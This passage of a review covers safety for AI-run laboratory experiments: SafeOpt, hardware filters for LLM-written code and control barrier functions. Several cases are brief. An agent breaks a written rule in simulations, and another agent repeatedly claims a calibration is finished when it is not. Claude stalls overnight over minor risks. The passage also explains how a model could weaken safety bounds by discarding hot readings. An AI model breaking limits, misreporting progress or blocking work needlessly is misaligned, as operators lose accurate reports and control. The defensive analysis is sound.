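Palladium is in 12% of the possible combinations, so finding it is easy unless a method avoids it. Claude probably avoided it because earlier research had found palladium oxide relatively inactive. Prior knowledge, which had helped language models in the gene screens, was a handicap here. Restricting the language model to strategy and ranking prevented this problem, but active search did just as well without a language model. The researchers also chose the test's target in hindsight, measuring how quickly each method would reach the family of catalysts that the live campaign had already found. All the researchers work for Lila Sciences, which funded the study and may seek patents on the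 materials.

### Dividing a batch

In *Agentic Resource Allocation for Batch Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization in Autonomous Materials Discovery*, Robinson, Padhy and colleagues (2026) gave the language model an even narrower job. GPT-4o decided how many of the five alloys in each batch to use for exploitation and how many for exploration, and the optimizer chose the alloys. The researchers simulated two problems, one with 9,454 heat-resistant alloys and one with 331,227 magnetic alloys, and ran each method 25 times from shared starting points.

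They tried two versions of the agent. One explored only when progress slowed, while the other weighed more information about the campaign and had no fixed decision rules. The score measures how close a campaign comes to the best possible set of trade-offs between properties, with a maximum of 1. The table gives average results for the heat-resistant alloys.

| Method of dividing the batch | Batches to reach a score of 0.9 | Final score when cuts ended the campaign after ten batches |
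|---|---|---|
| Exploitation only | 6.2 | 0.949 |
| Agent that explores when progress slows | 6.8 | 0.941 |
| Agent without fixed rules | 7.4 | 0.934 |
| Fixed schedule, exploring first | 9.8 | 0.949 |

Pure exploitation, which needs no language model, was the fastest. On the magnetic alloys, the four methods' final scores in the full campaign were statistically indistinguishable. The agents did better on a measure of how much each batch should reveal about the best trade-offs. The agent without fixed rules gathered 37% more of this information than pure exploitation on the heat-resistant alloys and 49% more on the magnetic ones. That could be useful if a laboratory later changed its goals, but Robinson and colleagues did not test this.

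The agents also learned of budget cuts one round in advance and could respond to them. After a cut in the heat-resistant alloy campaign, the agent that explored when progress was slow reduced its exploration from about 1.4 places per batch to 0.6, but the agent without fixed rules hardly changed its allocation. When two cuts ended the campaign after ten batches, three of this second agent's 25 runs never reached a score of 0.9, while every run of pure exploitation reached it. Robinson and colleagues suggest that ten rounds gave the agent too little history to base its decisions on.

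## SafeOpt: an optimizer that tries only settings it predicts to be safe

Neither BORA's theorem nor LGBO's rules out a dangerous experiment. In safe Bayesian optimization, the optimizer predicts how close each untested setting will come to a safety limit, and it may choose only settings that should stay within the limit even if the prediction is somewhat wrong. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) stated the problem and proposed an algorithm for it, SafeOpt. One of the paper's examples was electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord, where doctors want the strongest muscle response but cannot try patterns that might hurt the patient.

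### Four ingredients

SafeOpt needs the following:

- a safe starting point, meaning at least one setting that people already know to be safe
- a safety quantity, such as temperature, that an instrument measures in every experiment, with a limit on its value
- a confidence bound, which is the worst value of that quantity that the surrogate model considers plausible at a setting
- a safe set, which contains every setting whose worst plausible value is within the limit, and which grows as results arrive

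The 2015 version maximized the same quantity it used to judge safety. A muscle response below a threshold counted as unsafe. A reactor needs separate predictions for yield and temperature, which later versions provide. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025), for example, fits one Gaussian process to each safety quantity.

Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers settings that might be the best and settings whose results might enlarge the set. Of these, it runs the one with the widest confidence interval. Sui and colleagues compared this on simulated problems with a simpler rule that always picks the most promising safe setting. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it didn't try poor settings at the edge of the safe set, whose results would have added better settings to the set.

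### A reactor with a limit of 80 °C

For example, a reactor might have to stay at or below 80 °C, with a thermometer recording the peak temperature of each run. The laboratory allows a setting only if the predicted peak plus two standard deviations is at most 80 °C.

| Setting | Predicted peak (°C) | Standard deviation | Bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 3 | 76 | Allowed |
| B | 74 | 5 | 84 | Refused |
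| B, after a test of A | 74 | 2.5 | 79 | Allowed |

The optimizer cannot choose B until the bound falls, even if B has by far the highest expected improvement in yield.

The laboratory runs A, and an accurate thermometer reads exactly 70 °C. If the temperatures at A and B have a correlation of 0.87, this result halves B's standard deviation and leaves its predicted peak unchanged, so B enters the safe set. A reading of 71 °C would have raised the prediction for B to 75.4 °C and its bound to 80.4 °C, keeping B out. According to the model, the 70 °C reading lowers B's chance of exceeding the limit from 12% to 0.8%.

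The original SafeOpt enlarges the safe set slightly differently, using a Lipschitz constant, which is the maximum rate at which the safety quantity can change. If the peak can rise by at most 2 °C for each extra millilitre of reagent per minute, then A's bound of 76 °C means that every setting up to 2 mL per minute away is also safe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) removed the need for this constant and used two standard deviations, as in the table, to tune small flying robots.

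### What the theorem promises

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, say 99%, every experiment in the campaign stays within the limit and, after enough experiments, SafeOpt finds a setting almost as good as the best one it can reach safely. The 99% applies to both results together over the whole campaign, not to each experiment separately.

The proof assumes that the starting settings really are safe, that the number of possible settings is finite, that measurement errors are bounded and average out to zero, and that the Lipschitz constant is known. It also requires a number B that limits how large and how irregular the true surface is, as measured by the kernel. SafeOpt then multiplies the standard deviation by √β, where

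β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ)

Here t is the number of the experiment, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and γ measures how much t experiments can reveal. For the tenth experiment, with δ = 0.01 and both B and γ equal to 1, the multiplier is about 314. With a bound that wide, the optimizer would hardly ever change the reactor's starting settings.

In practice, researchers use a multiplier of 2 or 3 instead. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, write that every earlier implementation they know of made a substitution of this kind, and that doing so removes the theoretical guarantee. A multiplier of 2 leaves a 2.3% chance of a violation when the bound is exactly at the limit. If 50 experiments all had bounds at the limit and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be 68%. This figure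 is pessimistic because most experiments are further inside the safe set, but it shows how a small risk per experiment can add up to a large one over a campaign.

Newer formulas keep the guarantee with much smaller multipliers, but they still depend on a limit like B. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive such a limit from what they know about a machine, and in their simulations an incorrect value led to significant safety violations. Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a maximum measurement error. If the thermometer reads 70 °C at A and is off by at most 1 °C, and the peak rises by at most 2 °C per extra millilitre per minute, then settings within 4.5 mL per minute of A are safe. The Gaussian process only decides which of these settings to try, so errors in its standard deviations can waste experiments but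 can't make LoSBO try a dangerous setting.

LoSBO is easier to check because a chemist can discuss a rate of temperature change, but the constant has to come from physics or a good simulation. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer paper behind this work, points out that estimating the constant by experiment would require experiments already known to be safe.

### Hard limits and penalties

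*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safe optimization from constrained optimization, in which only the final answer has to be within the limit. A common constrained method scores each setting by multiplying its expected improvement by the probability that it is within the limit. Suppose the expected improvement in yield is 2 points at A and 5 at B. Before the test of A, B has an 88% chance of staying below 80 °C, so its score is 4.4. A's score can't exceed 2, so the constrained method runs B, while SafeOpt would not.

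As the first section explained, a promising enough setting can outweigh a penalty subtracted for risk. Even a penalty of 30 points for exceeding 80 °C would take only about 3.5 points off B's score, because B's risk is 12%. The laboratory would also have to set the penalty before it knew how attractive the dangerous settings would look.

Penalties and constrained methods are still the better choice when a failure, such as a blocked nozzle or a gel that doesn't set, wastes only one run. Allowing a few failures may even help, because the optimizer can then explore more widely. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* makes the same point about robots whose crashes do no damage. Stenger and colleagues also describe methods with a fixed budget of failures, which would suit a laboratory with only a few spare reaction vessels.

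### Tuning two accelerators

The best physical tests of SafeOpt come from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. In *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019), Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues used SafeOpt to tune SwissFEL, an accelerator that produces X-ray laser pulses. SafeOpt needs a grid of possible settings, which quickly becomes too large as variables are added. With 50 values per variable, two variables give 2,500 combinations and ten give about 10^17. Kirschner and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt along one line through the space at a time.

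Experts on the machine selected between 5 and 40 variables for the tests. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the pulses had more energy than at the experts' previous setting. In a direct comparison, the safe version of the method stayed within its limit and converged faster, because the limit left less space to search. Machine time was scarce, so the researchers ran each method only twice in their comparison with a standard optimizer.

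In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) later adjusted magnets in a more powerful machine, the institute's proton accelerator, whose beam carries 1.3 megawatts. Stray protons can damage the equipment, so an automatic safety system called an interlock cuts the beam when a sensor reading passes its limit.

| Test | Methods that triggered the interlock | Methods that did not |
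|---|---|---|
| Low beam intensity, 5 magnets | Nelder–Mead, a standard search method, at step 12; Bayesian optimization without safety limits at step 19 | All safe versions; CMA-ES, another standard method, though it passed a warning limit |
| Full intensity, 16 magnets, 224 limits | CMA-ES after 50 steps; one safe version after 110 | Another safe version, in both of its runs |

The method was designed never to exceed a limit, but it did so on a real machine, where the interlock prevented an accident. In the full-intensity test, the researchers had combined the 224 signals into one by taking the highest, and they had left no margin below the limit. The combined signal can change direction abruptly when a different sensor becomes the highest, and a smooth model predicts such changes badly. The researchers suspect that either this or a noisy sensor caused the error, and they recommend a margin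 and a more cautious model.

### How the guarantee fails

If the surrogate model is wrong about the surface, its bounds are wrong too. Kirschner and colleagues show in a simulation that an optimizer can choose an unsafe setting right after its first measurement if it overestimates the distance over which temperature, or any other safety quantity, stays correlated. In the reactor example, if the true correlation between A and B is 0.3 instead of the assumed 0.87, testing A barely reduces the uncertainty about B, and the real chance of exceeding 80 °C is about 10%, not the 0.8% the model reports.

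The model's assumption about untested settings matters just as much. Suppose its standard deviation is 10 °C wherever it has no data. If it predicts 40 °C there, every untested setting has a bound of 60 °C and is allowed. If it predicts 70 °C, the bound is 90 °C and the optimizer must first gather evidence. In the 2022 study, Kirschner and colleagues scaled their data so that the model treated every setting as unsafe until measurements showed otherwise.

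Runaway heating is harder to handle because the danger appears suddenly. Suppose the cooling jacket is set to 50, 55 and 60 °C in three runs and the reaction peaks at 56, 62 and 68 °C. A smooth model might predict a peak of 74 °C for a jacket at 65 °C, with a standard deviation of 2.5 °C, and SafeOpt would then allow the run. If runaway begins somewhere between 60 and 65 °C, the peak could be far above 80 °C, with no sign of this in the first three results. A Lipschitz constant helps only if it is large enough to cover the jump, and a constant that large would keep the optimizer close to its starting point. The laboratory needs to find where runaway begins in another way, such as by measuring the heat released by a very small sample, and exclude that region in advance.

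SafeOpt also can't guard against dangers that it doesn't measure. For example, a reactor can stay at 70 °C while a side reaction fills it with gas. In the SwissFEL test, the optimizer couldn't use the monitors that detect lost electrons, for technical reasons. The safety limit was instead a minimum pulse energy, which protects the work of the scientists using the beam. The test therefore shows that SafeOpt can keep to a limit, but not that it protected the machine from electron losses.

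SafeOpt cannot start without settings already known to be safe. For a new reaction, chemists may have to find them through small, dilute trials. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) takes its starting set from earlier problems in tuning mobile network antennas. A chemist could similarly borrow conditions from a related reaction, but only if the two reactions release heat similarly, which is part of what the experiments would be meant to find out.

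### Slower searches and unreachable settings

A cautious optimizer needs more experiments, and many more if the laboratory overestimates how quickly temperature can change. For example, a reactor might start at 60 °C and warm by 2 °C for each extra millilitre of reagent per minute. The thermometer may be off by 1 °C, so LoSBO allows readings of at most 79 °C. If the laboratory assumes that the temperature could rise by 4 °C per millilitre per minute, each test can close half of the remaining gap. The readings would be 60, 69.5, 74.3 and 76.6 °C, so three tests after the first reading come within 2.4 °C of the maximum allowed reading. If the laboratory assumes 20 °C per millilitre per minute, each test closes only a tenth of the gap, and getting equally close takes 20 tests.

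SafeOpt may also use experiments to check the safety of settings that nobody would want to use. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) addresses this with an add-on that lets any other algorithm suggest settings and tests for safety only where a suggestion requires it.

Limiting the optimizer to small steps made the work on the proton accelerator faster, because the accelerator needed time to settle after large changes. The version that could move freely within the safe set took about 1.5 times as long.

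SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap between two safe regions, however many experiments it runs. If a reactor is safe at feed rates below 4 and above 7 mL per minute but not between them, an optimizer that starts at 3 can never reach a better setting at 8. Sui and colleagues therefore promise only the best setting reachable from the starting point. *GoSafe* (2021), an extension of SafeOpt for robots, aims to find the best safe setting in any region, and relies on a backup controller that can take over when a test becomes dangerous. A chemical reactor would need emergency cooling that works faster than the reaction heats up. Without it, chemists would have to establish a second safe starting point on the far side of the gap.

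### Chemistry and materials

SafeOpt is used mainly in robotics and control engineering. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that tuned controllers on real hardware, and even there most used ordinary Bayesian optimization without safety limits. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review of methods for materials research, cites the SafeOpt paper, but no published chemistry or materials campaign from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used the algorithm.

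Speed may be one reason. SwissFEL took 15 minutes to run 600 steps, while the dye-mixing robot, at 4.5 minutes per well, would have taken 45 hours. For many reactions, even a few dozen experiments take longer than 45 hours, and a chemist who can run only 50 may prefer to set conservative limits by hand and let the optimizer search freely within them.

The closest recent work in chemistry, *Synergizing Physically Constrained MCMC and Chemical-Informed Gaussian Processes for Reaction Network Discovery* (2026), builds thermodynamics and the conservation of matter into its model. On a benchmark for styrene epoxidation, a reaction that adds oxygen to a small molecule, the method's cumulative regret was 74% lower than the figure reported for ordinary Bayesian optimization. The paper presents this approach as "safety-by-design", but physical laws exclude only impossible outcomes. A runaway reaction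 is physically possible, so a laboratory would still need a temperature limit.

### What a language model could add

SafeOpt relies on people to specify what could go wrong, and a language model's prior knowledge could help them. Before a campaign, the model could read the list of ingredients and warn that two of them release gas when mixed, so the laboratory would know to measure pressure as well as temperature. It could also suggest a lower temperature limit because a solvent boils at 78 °C, or find published conditions that chemists could check and use as a starting point. People would review these suggestions, so a false alarm would waste some time and a missed hazard would leave the laboratory no worse off than before, provided nobody treats the lack of a warning as evidence of safety.

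No published study seems to have combined a language model with SafeOpt or a similar safe set. *LLINBO* (2025) has the word "trustworthy" in its full title, but it uses the language model to find good early experiments and a surrogate model to refine the search, much as BORA does. Stenger and colleagues list safety and reliability among the open questions for such hybrids and call for thorough tests on hardware.

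The add-on by Turchetta and colleagues accepts suggestions from any source, so it could be combined with a language model. The language model would influence which settings were investigated, and measurements would determine which were allowed. For example, the language model might propose setting B for its high yield. The add-on would calculate a bound of 84 °C for B, block it for now, and test A first. If A came out at 70 °C, B's bound would fall to 79 °C and the laboratory could run it.

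This arrangement fails if the language model can lower the bound. LGBO lets a model's advice shift a prediction by up to one standard deviation. If the same mechanism applied to temperature, a model that was 90% confident that B runs cool could lower B's predicted peak from 74 to 69.5 °C. The bound would fall from 84 to 79.5 °C, and the laboratory would run B without any new measurements. Wrong advice about yield wastes an experiment, but wrong advice about temperature could destroy the reactor before any result arrived to correct it.

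A written instruction to respect the limit would not be enough either, since a rule against adding dyes was broken in the BORA simulations. It is safer to have ordinary code apply the lower of two limits, the one people approved and the one the language model proposes. If people set 80 °C and the model proposes 75, the limit becomes 75 and the optimizer can't yet try setting A, which has a bound of 76. If the model proposes 90, the limit stays at 80. An overly cautious model could stop the campaign this way, so people should be able to dismiss its additional limits, and that decision should not depend on the same model's approval.

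The language model could also weaken the bound indirectly. It might choose a kernel that assumes a longer correlation distance, add an untested setting to the list of safe starting points, or dismiss a hot reading as a sensor fault. The last is plausible in laboratories where an agent's job includes flagging failed samples. If A reached 78 °C and the agent discarded the reading, the safety model would continue to predict 70 °C. Temperature readings should therefore go straight from the instrument to the safety model, and only a person should be able to remove one.

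## Checks between the language model and the instruments

Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech let Anthropic's language model Claude run a routine measurement of protein concentration, which needs a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader to work in sequence. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, published on 27 August 2026, reports that foam in the samples caused errors, and that the researchers had to guide Claude to recognise these as physical failures rather than software bugs. Bubbles change the volume that a pipette draws up, cause its level sensors to misread and distort the final optical reading. Claude's first response produced more foam, according to Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the accounts that Anthropic's partners published, adds that Claude stirred up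 the extra bubbles by retrying the operation in the same well with different parameters. After the researchers told Claude to move to a clean well and mix less, it did so for the rest of the run.

None of these accounts mentions a command outside the equipment's limits. Retrying is also a sensible response to many errors, such as a dropped network connection. A simple deterministic check that blocks a well after a bubble error could have prevented the extra foam, but somebody would have had to anticipate bubbles.

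### Limits in a device description

The Model Hardware Standard gives agents a common way to operate laboratory and factory equipment. Each device gets a driver, software that translates general commands into ones specific to that device. For example, a "read" command might fetch a temperature and "write" might set one. People can use ordinary language to add facts that aren't in the code, such as the weight of a robotic arm. The driver then produces a reference file for the agent that lists what the device can measure and adjust, and which safety limits apply.

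A driver can enforce the limits stated in an instrument's file. Suppose the file for a heater gives a maximum of 80 °C and the agent requests 95 °C. If the limit exists only in the file, the agent may miss it and the heater will execute the command. A driver that checks every write command against the limit will reject the request even if the agent missed the limit.

Anthropic says the limits in the file "will be enforced", but its announcement does not explain how a sentence typed by a user becomes a rule that can reject a command. Partners give somewhat more detail. *Holding the Light* (2026), by the quantum computer maker QuEra, states that the standard enforces limits, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. MBF Bioscience, which makes microscope software, says that its driver, which is still in testing, validates a whole configuration before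 imaging starts and allows only a few settings to change during a run. On 29 August, noze found no public specification, compliance test suite or written security model, so outsiders cannot yet confirm these claims.

In the best published test, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop, and the system blocked all six before any device moved. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A system that missed a third of such faults would still have a 9% chance of blocking all six. The faults also concerned whether the equipment was ready to start, so the test gives little evidence of how the system would handle a request for 95 °C.

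Even perfect enforcement fails if the limits are wrong. Users can write the descriptions themselves or let an agent interview them about their equipment. If a chemist says a vessel tolerates 8 bar and the agent records 80, the driver will enforce the wrong limit. A person should compare each enforced value with the manufacturer's manual before the agent gets access. The labels need the same care, because a "read" command isn't always harmless. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an essay on the elmerdata.ai blog, points out that some measurements use up material or expose a specimen.

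Another way to limit what a language model can do is to remove it before routine operation begins. QuEra had Claude develop a program that restores a laser to its exact frequency after a disturbance. Claude tested ideas on the real laser, but the finished program is ordinary code that people can inspect and that runs without a language model. It succeeded in 695 of 700 trials and correctly reported failure in the other five. An earlier program written by people worked 58% of the time, according to noze. As with ÓPTIMA, whose search loop ran in a separate program, the language model's variability no longer affects each step. The program can still contain mistakes, but a laboratory can test the same code hundreds of times, which it can't do with an agent whose behavior may change from day to day.

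### When the language model checks its own work

A laboratory can also ask a language model to review its own plan. AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, turns plain-language instructions into protocols for a liquid handler and includes a self-checking step. Its developers compared 20 configurations on five experiments and found that self-checking improved results but also introduced new errors. A person reviews each protocol before the machine runs it.

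Whether a self-check helps depends on how good the first drafts are. Suppose the check corrects half of all faulty protocols but introduces errors into 5% of the correct ones. If 20% of first drafts are faulty, the check reduces the share to 14%. If only 4% are faulty, it raises the share to nearly 7%, because it spoils more protocols than it corrects. A laboratory that adopts a better model should therefore test again whether the self-check still helps.

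A model that reviews its own proposal may also repeat its original misunderstanding. At Genentech, a review by Claude would probably have approved the retry, since Claude had treated the problem as a software fault. A separate program can at least apply different information. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation software, describes a run in which a robotic arm could not find a rack of tubes. Claude used cameras to locate the rack and proposed a recovery, which the company's scheduling software assessed before carrying it out. Camera images then confirmed that the problem was gone. This is a vendor's account of one demonstration, and a misplaced rack is much easier to see than the cause of a bubble.

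### A filter for every program the agent writes

An agent that writes its own programs is harder to check than one that fills in a few settings. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 write programs for a trapped-ion experiment, in which electric fields hold charged atoms in a vacuum while lasers cool and measure them. The agent cannot reach the instruments directly. Each program it writes goes through a filter:

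1. Ordinary code screens the program for forbidden commands, such as those that would give it control of the host computer.
2. A simulator runs the program with software models in place of the instruments and lists every hardware operation that would follow.
3. The filter compares each operation with the limits that people have set for that device. These cover frequencies, amplitudes, phases, voltages and digital pulses.
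4. If every operation is within its limits, the filter issues a token, a digital permit that works once and only for that exact request. If any operation exceeds a limit, the filter blocks the program.

The filter blocks a program and refers it to a person if the program uses a device with no recorded limits or if the simulator's result is inconclusive.

Simulation matters because a program's text may not show how high it will drive a device's output. Suppose an output has a limit of 5 volts, and a program starts at zero and adds half a volt 12 times. The only voltage increment in the text is 0.5, well under the limit. The simulator's list shows 5.5 volts at the eleventh step, so the filter blocks the whole program before any of it runs.

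The filter doesn't use a language model to make its decision, so the same program and limits always produce the same result. In a test, it approved all 631 realistic calibration programs, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 0.5% for work of that kind. A low rate matters because people tend to bypass a check that often stops legitimate work.

Some operations always require a person, such as turning off the electric field that holds the ions, which would lose them all and force the researchers to load new ones. The agent also has no access to the most hazardous equipment. The filter blocks any program that operates the valve letting oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The agent has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms, which is a stronger safeguard than asking it not to use the oven.

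The filter protects only the devices and limits that people have declared, and neither its code screening nor its simulation is complete.

Within these limits, the agent built a calibration procedure in five stages, four of them without advice from the operator. Wang and colleagues also connected the system to a second experiment, at the University of Maryland, where it operated the live control equipment. Because there were no ions in the trap, the test showed that the software was portable but not that the agent could calibrate the second machine.

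### Safe-SDL's operating conditions

The trapped-ion filter checks a program before it runs. A chemical reactor also needs checks during the run, because its temperature can change while the command stays the same. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes defined operating conditions, control barrier functions and staged execution, which together cover checks both before and during the run.

The operating conditions specify where the system may work. The paper takes the idea from self-driving cars, whose makers define the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself. In a laboratory, the state x includes temperatures, pressures, positions and stocks of material. Each requirement becomes a function that must not exceed zero:

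cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every requirement i

For a reactor with a limit of 80 °C, the function is c = T − 80, where T is the temperature. At 75 °C, c is −5, so the condition holds. Other functions can cover pressure, chemicals that must not be mixed, areas a robotic arm must not enter, and steps that must happen in a certain order. All the conditions must hold at once.

A reactor at 79 °C is within an 80 °C limit but may be heating so fast that nothing can keep it below 80 °C. The laboratory therefore also has to limit how quickly the temperature approaches 80 °C.

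### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the boundary and negative outside. The controller accepts a command u only if

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which the margin changes without any command. The second is the change the command causes. The third, α(h), is the maximum rate at which the margin may shrink, which decreases as the system nears the boundary and is zero there.

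With one variable, the rule is simple. For the reactor, the margin is h = 80 − T. Suppose the reaction warms the vessel by 0.3 °C per minute, and the heating or cooling system changes the temperature by a further u °C per minute. If the laboratory chooses α(h) = 0.1h, the inequality becomes

−0.3 − u + 0.1(80 − T) ≥ 0

To heat the reactor quickly, an agent might request u = 1 at every temperature. The controller changes the request only as much as needed to satisfy the inequality.

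| Temperature (°C) | Margin (°C) | Fastest permitted warming (°C per minute) | Highest permitted u | Command after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.0, unchanged |
| 75 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 78 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1, gentle cooling |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3, enough cooling to stop the rise |

At 78 °C, the controller replaces a request to heat with an order to cool. If the reactor started at 60 °C and always warmed at the fastest permitted rate, it would reach 72.6 °C after 10 minutes and 77.3 °C after 20, but would never exceed 80 °C.

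SafeOpt determines whether the laboratory may try a setting before an experiment starts. A barrier function corrects commands while the experiment is running, so a laboratory could use both.

The guarantee holds only if, at every point in the safe region, some available command satisfies the inequality. Suppose the cooling system can offset at most 0.2 °C of warming per minute, and the reactor still warms by 0.1 °C per minute at full cooling. Above 79 °C, no available command would satisfy the inequality, and the reactor would pass 80 °C even at full cooling. A runaway reaction would warm the reactor faster still, so the laboratory would have to stop much earlier or install stronger cooling.

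The controller also needs frequent and accurate readings. At 60 °C, it may let the reactor warm by 2 °C per minute. If the next reading came 15 minutes later, the temperature could have reached 90 °C. A thermometer that reads 3 °C too low would let the true temperature approach 83 °C.

### Staged execution

*Safe-SDL* treats each physical operation like a bank transfer, which a computer either completes in full or cancels. When the agent submits a request, the software reserves the equipment and records its current state. It then simulates the operation and tests the result against the safety conditions before carrying out the operation on the instruments. Sensors monitor the run, and the software aborts it if the readings differ too much from the prediction. After the run, the software confirms that the equipment has reached the intended state and releases it for the next request.

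Recording the current state lets the software catch errors that aren't visible in a single command. For example, adding 1 mL to a 5 mL vial is normally harmless, but it causes a spill if the vial already contains 4.5 mL. Reserving the equipment prevents a related accident, in which two agents each detect room for 1 mL and both add it.

Unlike a failed bank transfer, an experiment that fails halfway cannot be undone once the reagents have reacted. *Safe-SDL* provides for an "appropriate rollback" after a failure, which for many chemical steps can only mean making the vessel safe and discarding its contents. The simulation also covers only what its makers included. Claude's retry at Genentech would have passed a simulation of the liquid handler that tracked volumes but not foam, although the final comparison with a measured volume might have revealed the problem.

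### What *Safe-SDL* proves and what it tests

The mathematical part is the best established, because it rests on a proof from control theory that a system which starts in the safe region stays there as long as every command satisfies the barrier inequality. The proof assumes an accurate model of the system, continuous measurement and a strong enough control input. *Safe-SDL* also recommends formal verification, in which software checks a small program against every sequence of inputs that its model allows. Its example is Safe-ROS, a robot control system with rules such as stopping within a set time after detecting a nearby obstacle. Verifying the program can't show that the obstacle sensor works.

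*Safe-SDL* requires each operation to pass a simulation before it runs, with simple models for routine tasks and detailed physics for risky ones. To the extent that the model is accurate, passing is evidence that the planned operation is safe, but it doesn't show that the three mechanisms together make a laboratory safer.

The *Safe-SDL* abstract cites existing systems that use some of the same principles, including the laboratory software UniLabOS and Osprey, but reports no trial of all three mechanisms together on one laboratory's hardware. It also cites LabSafety Bench, a benchmark on which current language models showed serious safety failures. That result supports having checks outside the model, but it doesn't measure how many accidents these checks would prevent. The trapped-ion filter is narrower than *Safe-SDL*, but Wang and colleagues have operated it on working instruments.

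### Why a valid command can still be a bad experiment

Checks on commands compare numbers with limits, so a useless experiment can pass. In the protein campaign, a plate that could not make any protein passed validation because the volumes were acceptable. For this reason, Wang and colleagues use their filter only to protect hardware. To determine whether an experiment makes sense, they rely on the agent, its results and the operator.

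In their own experiment, the agent wasted time without breaking a rule. Power lines produce a magnetic field that oscillates 60 times a second and disturbs the ions. The agent tried to cancel it with a coil, adjusting the overall strength and timing of one compensating signal. But the disturbance also contains faster components, and the coil and its amplifier shift the phase of each component by a different amount. A delay of one millisecond shifts a 60 Hz component by about 22 degrees and a 180 Hz component by about 65. If the two need shifts of 22 and 90 degrees, no single delay can correct both.

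The agent still kept tuning the two settings and repeatedly reported that it had finished. The operator had to suggest better diagnostics and point out that the approach had reached its limit. After the agent switched to correcting each component separately, the ions kept their quantum state for about 1.5 milliseconds. Without compensation, the first collapse came after 0.18 milliseconds.

The same model answered the underlying physics questions correctly when the researchers later asked them in fresh conversations, so the agent's mistake wasn't due to missing knowledge. They suspect that the long record of earlier attempts kept the model within its original approach, though they base this on a single campaign. A laboratory could easily act on the idea by having ordinary code detect a poor fit or a lack of progress, then giving the model the problem again without the history. The Liverpool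 work, in which GPT-5.1 stuck to one recipe, might have been a suitable case for such a reset.

Limits on commands also don't prevent misleading measurements. Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory automation company, measured 9,143 dispensed volumes to learn how precisely its equipment pipetted. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, about a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates. The machines had worked correctly, but an optimizer trained on the data would have attributed that variation to the pipetting. The company had to redesign the experiment, for instance by dispensing in random order, so that pipetting no longer varied with position on the plate.

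Whether an experiment is bad can also depend on what is in the plate. At Carnegie Mellon, an agent measured how a response changed with concentration and found that the readings levelled off at the top of the range. Without human input, it discarded the plate, halved the highest concentration and repeated the experiment on a new plate. This was reasonable because the wells contained a harmless dye, but the same valid commands would have destroyed the last of a patient's sample. A rule can prevent this only if the software has a record of which plates are irreplaceable.

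### Human approval at high throughput

People can supply this kind of context. A chemist may know that a sample is the last one, that a supplier has changed a reagent, or that two ingredients become hazardous together. Osprey uses such knowledge by requiring a person to explicitly approve a complete plan before any hardware moves. The plan lists the order of the steps, the resources they need and a safety assessment, so the reviewer can see more than one command at a time.

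Review takes time, however. At one minute each, a person would need about 490 hours, or 12 working weeks, to read the 29,527 recipes tested in the protein campaign. Reviewing the 480 plates for five minutes each would take 40 hours and could catch only the two reported as fundamentally flawed, each containing about $10 worth of ingredients. That would be a poor use of an expert's time, but a five-minute review would be worthwhile before an experiment that uses the only available sample.

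Reviewers also pay less attention when nearly every request is acceptable. *Safe-SDL* warns that a constant stream of data makes operators less vigilant, and it recommends displays that highlight unusual events and hide routine ones. In the protein campaign, a reviewer would have approved an average of 239 good plates for each bad one. After the first hundred, the reviewer may approve plates without checking them.

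Even an attentive reviewer can't find an error that isn't visible in the request. When GPT-5.1 miscalculated the amount of platinum at Liverpool, its recipes still listed ordinary volumes of solution, so a chemist would have had to see the calculation to notice the mistake. Approval before a run also can't deal with a bubble that forms during it.

Approval may also fail because nobody is there to give it. QuEra found that Claude often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it considered slightly risky, and some experiments were held up all night until someone answered. QuEra preferred this to a reckless agent. Waiting until morning is safe with a laser but not with a reaction that gives off heat, so the laboratory has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers each request. At the University of Washington, an agent monitoring a DNA-copying reaction asked a researcher whether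 to stop or continue. When told to stop, it cooled the sample to 4 °C and held it there. That cold hold could also have been the default if the researcher had been away.

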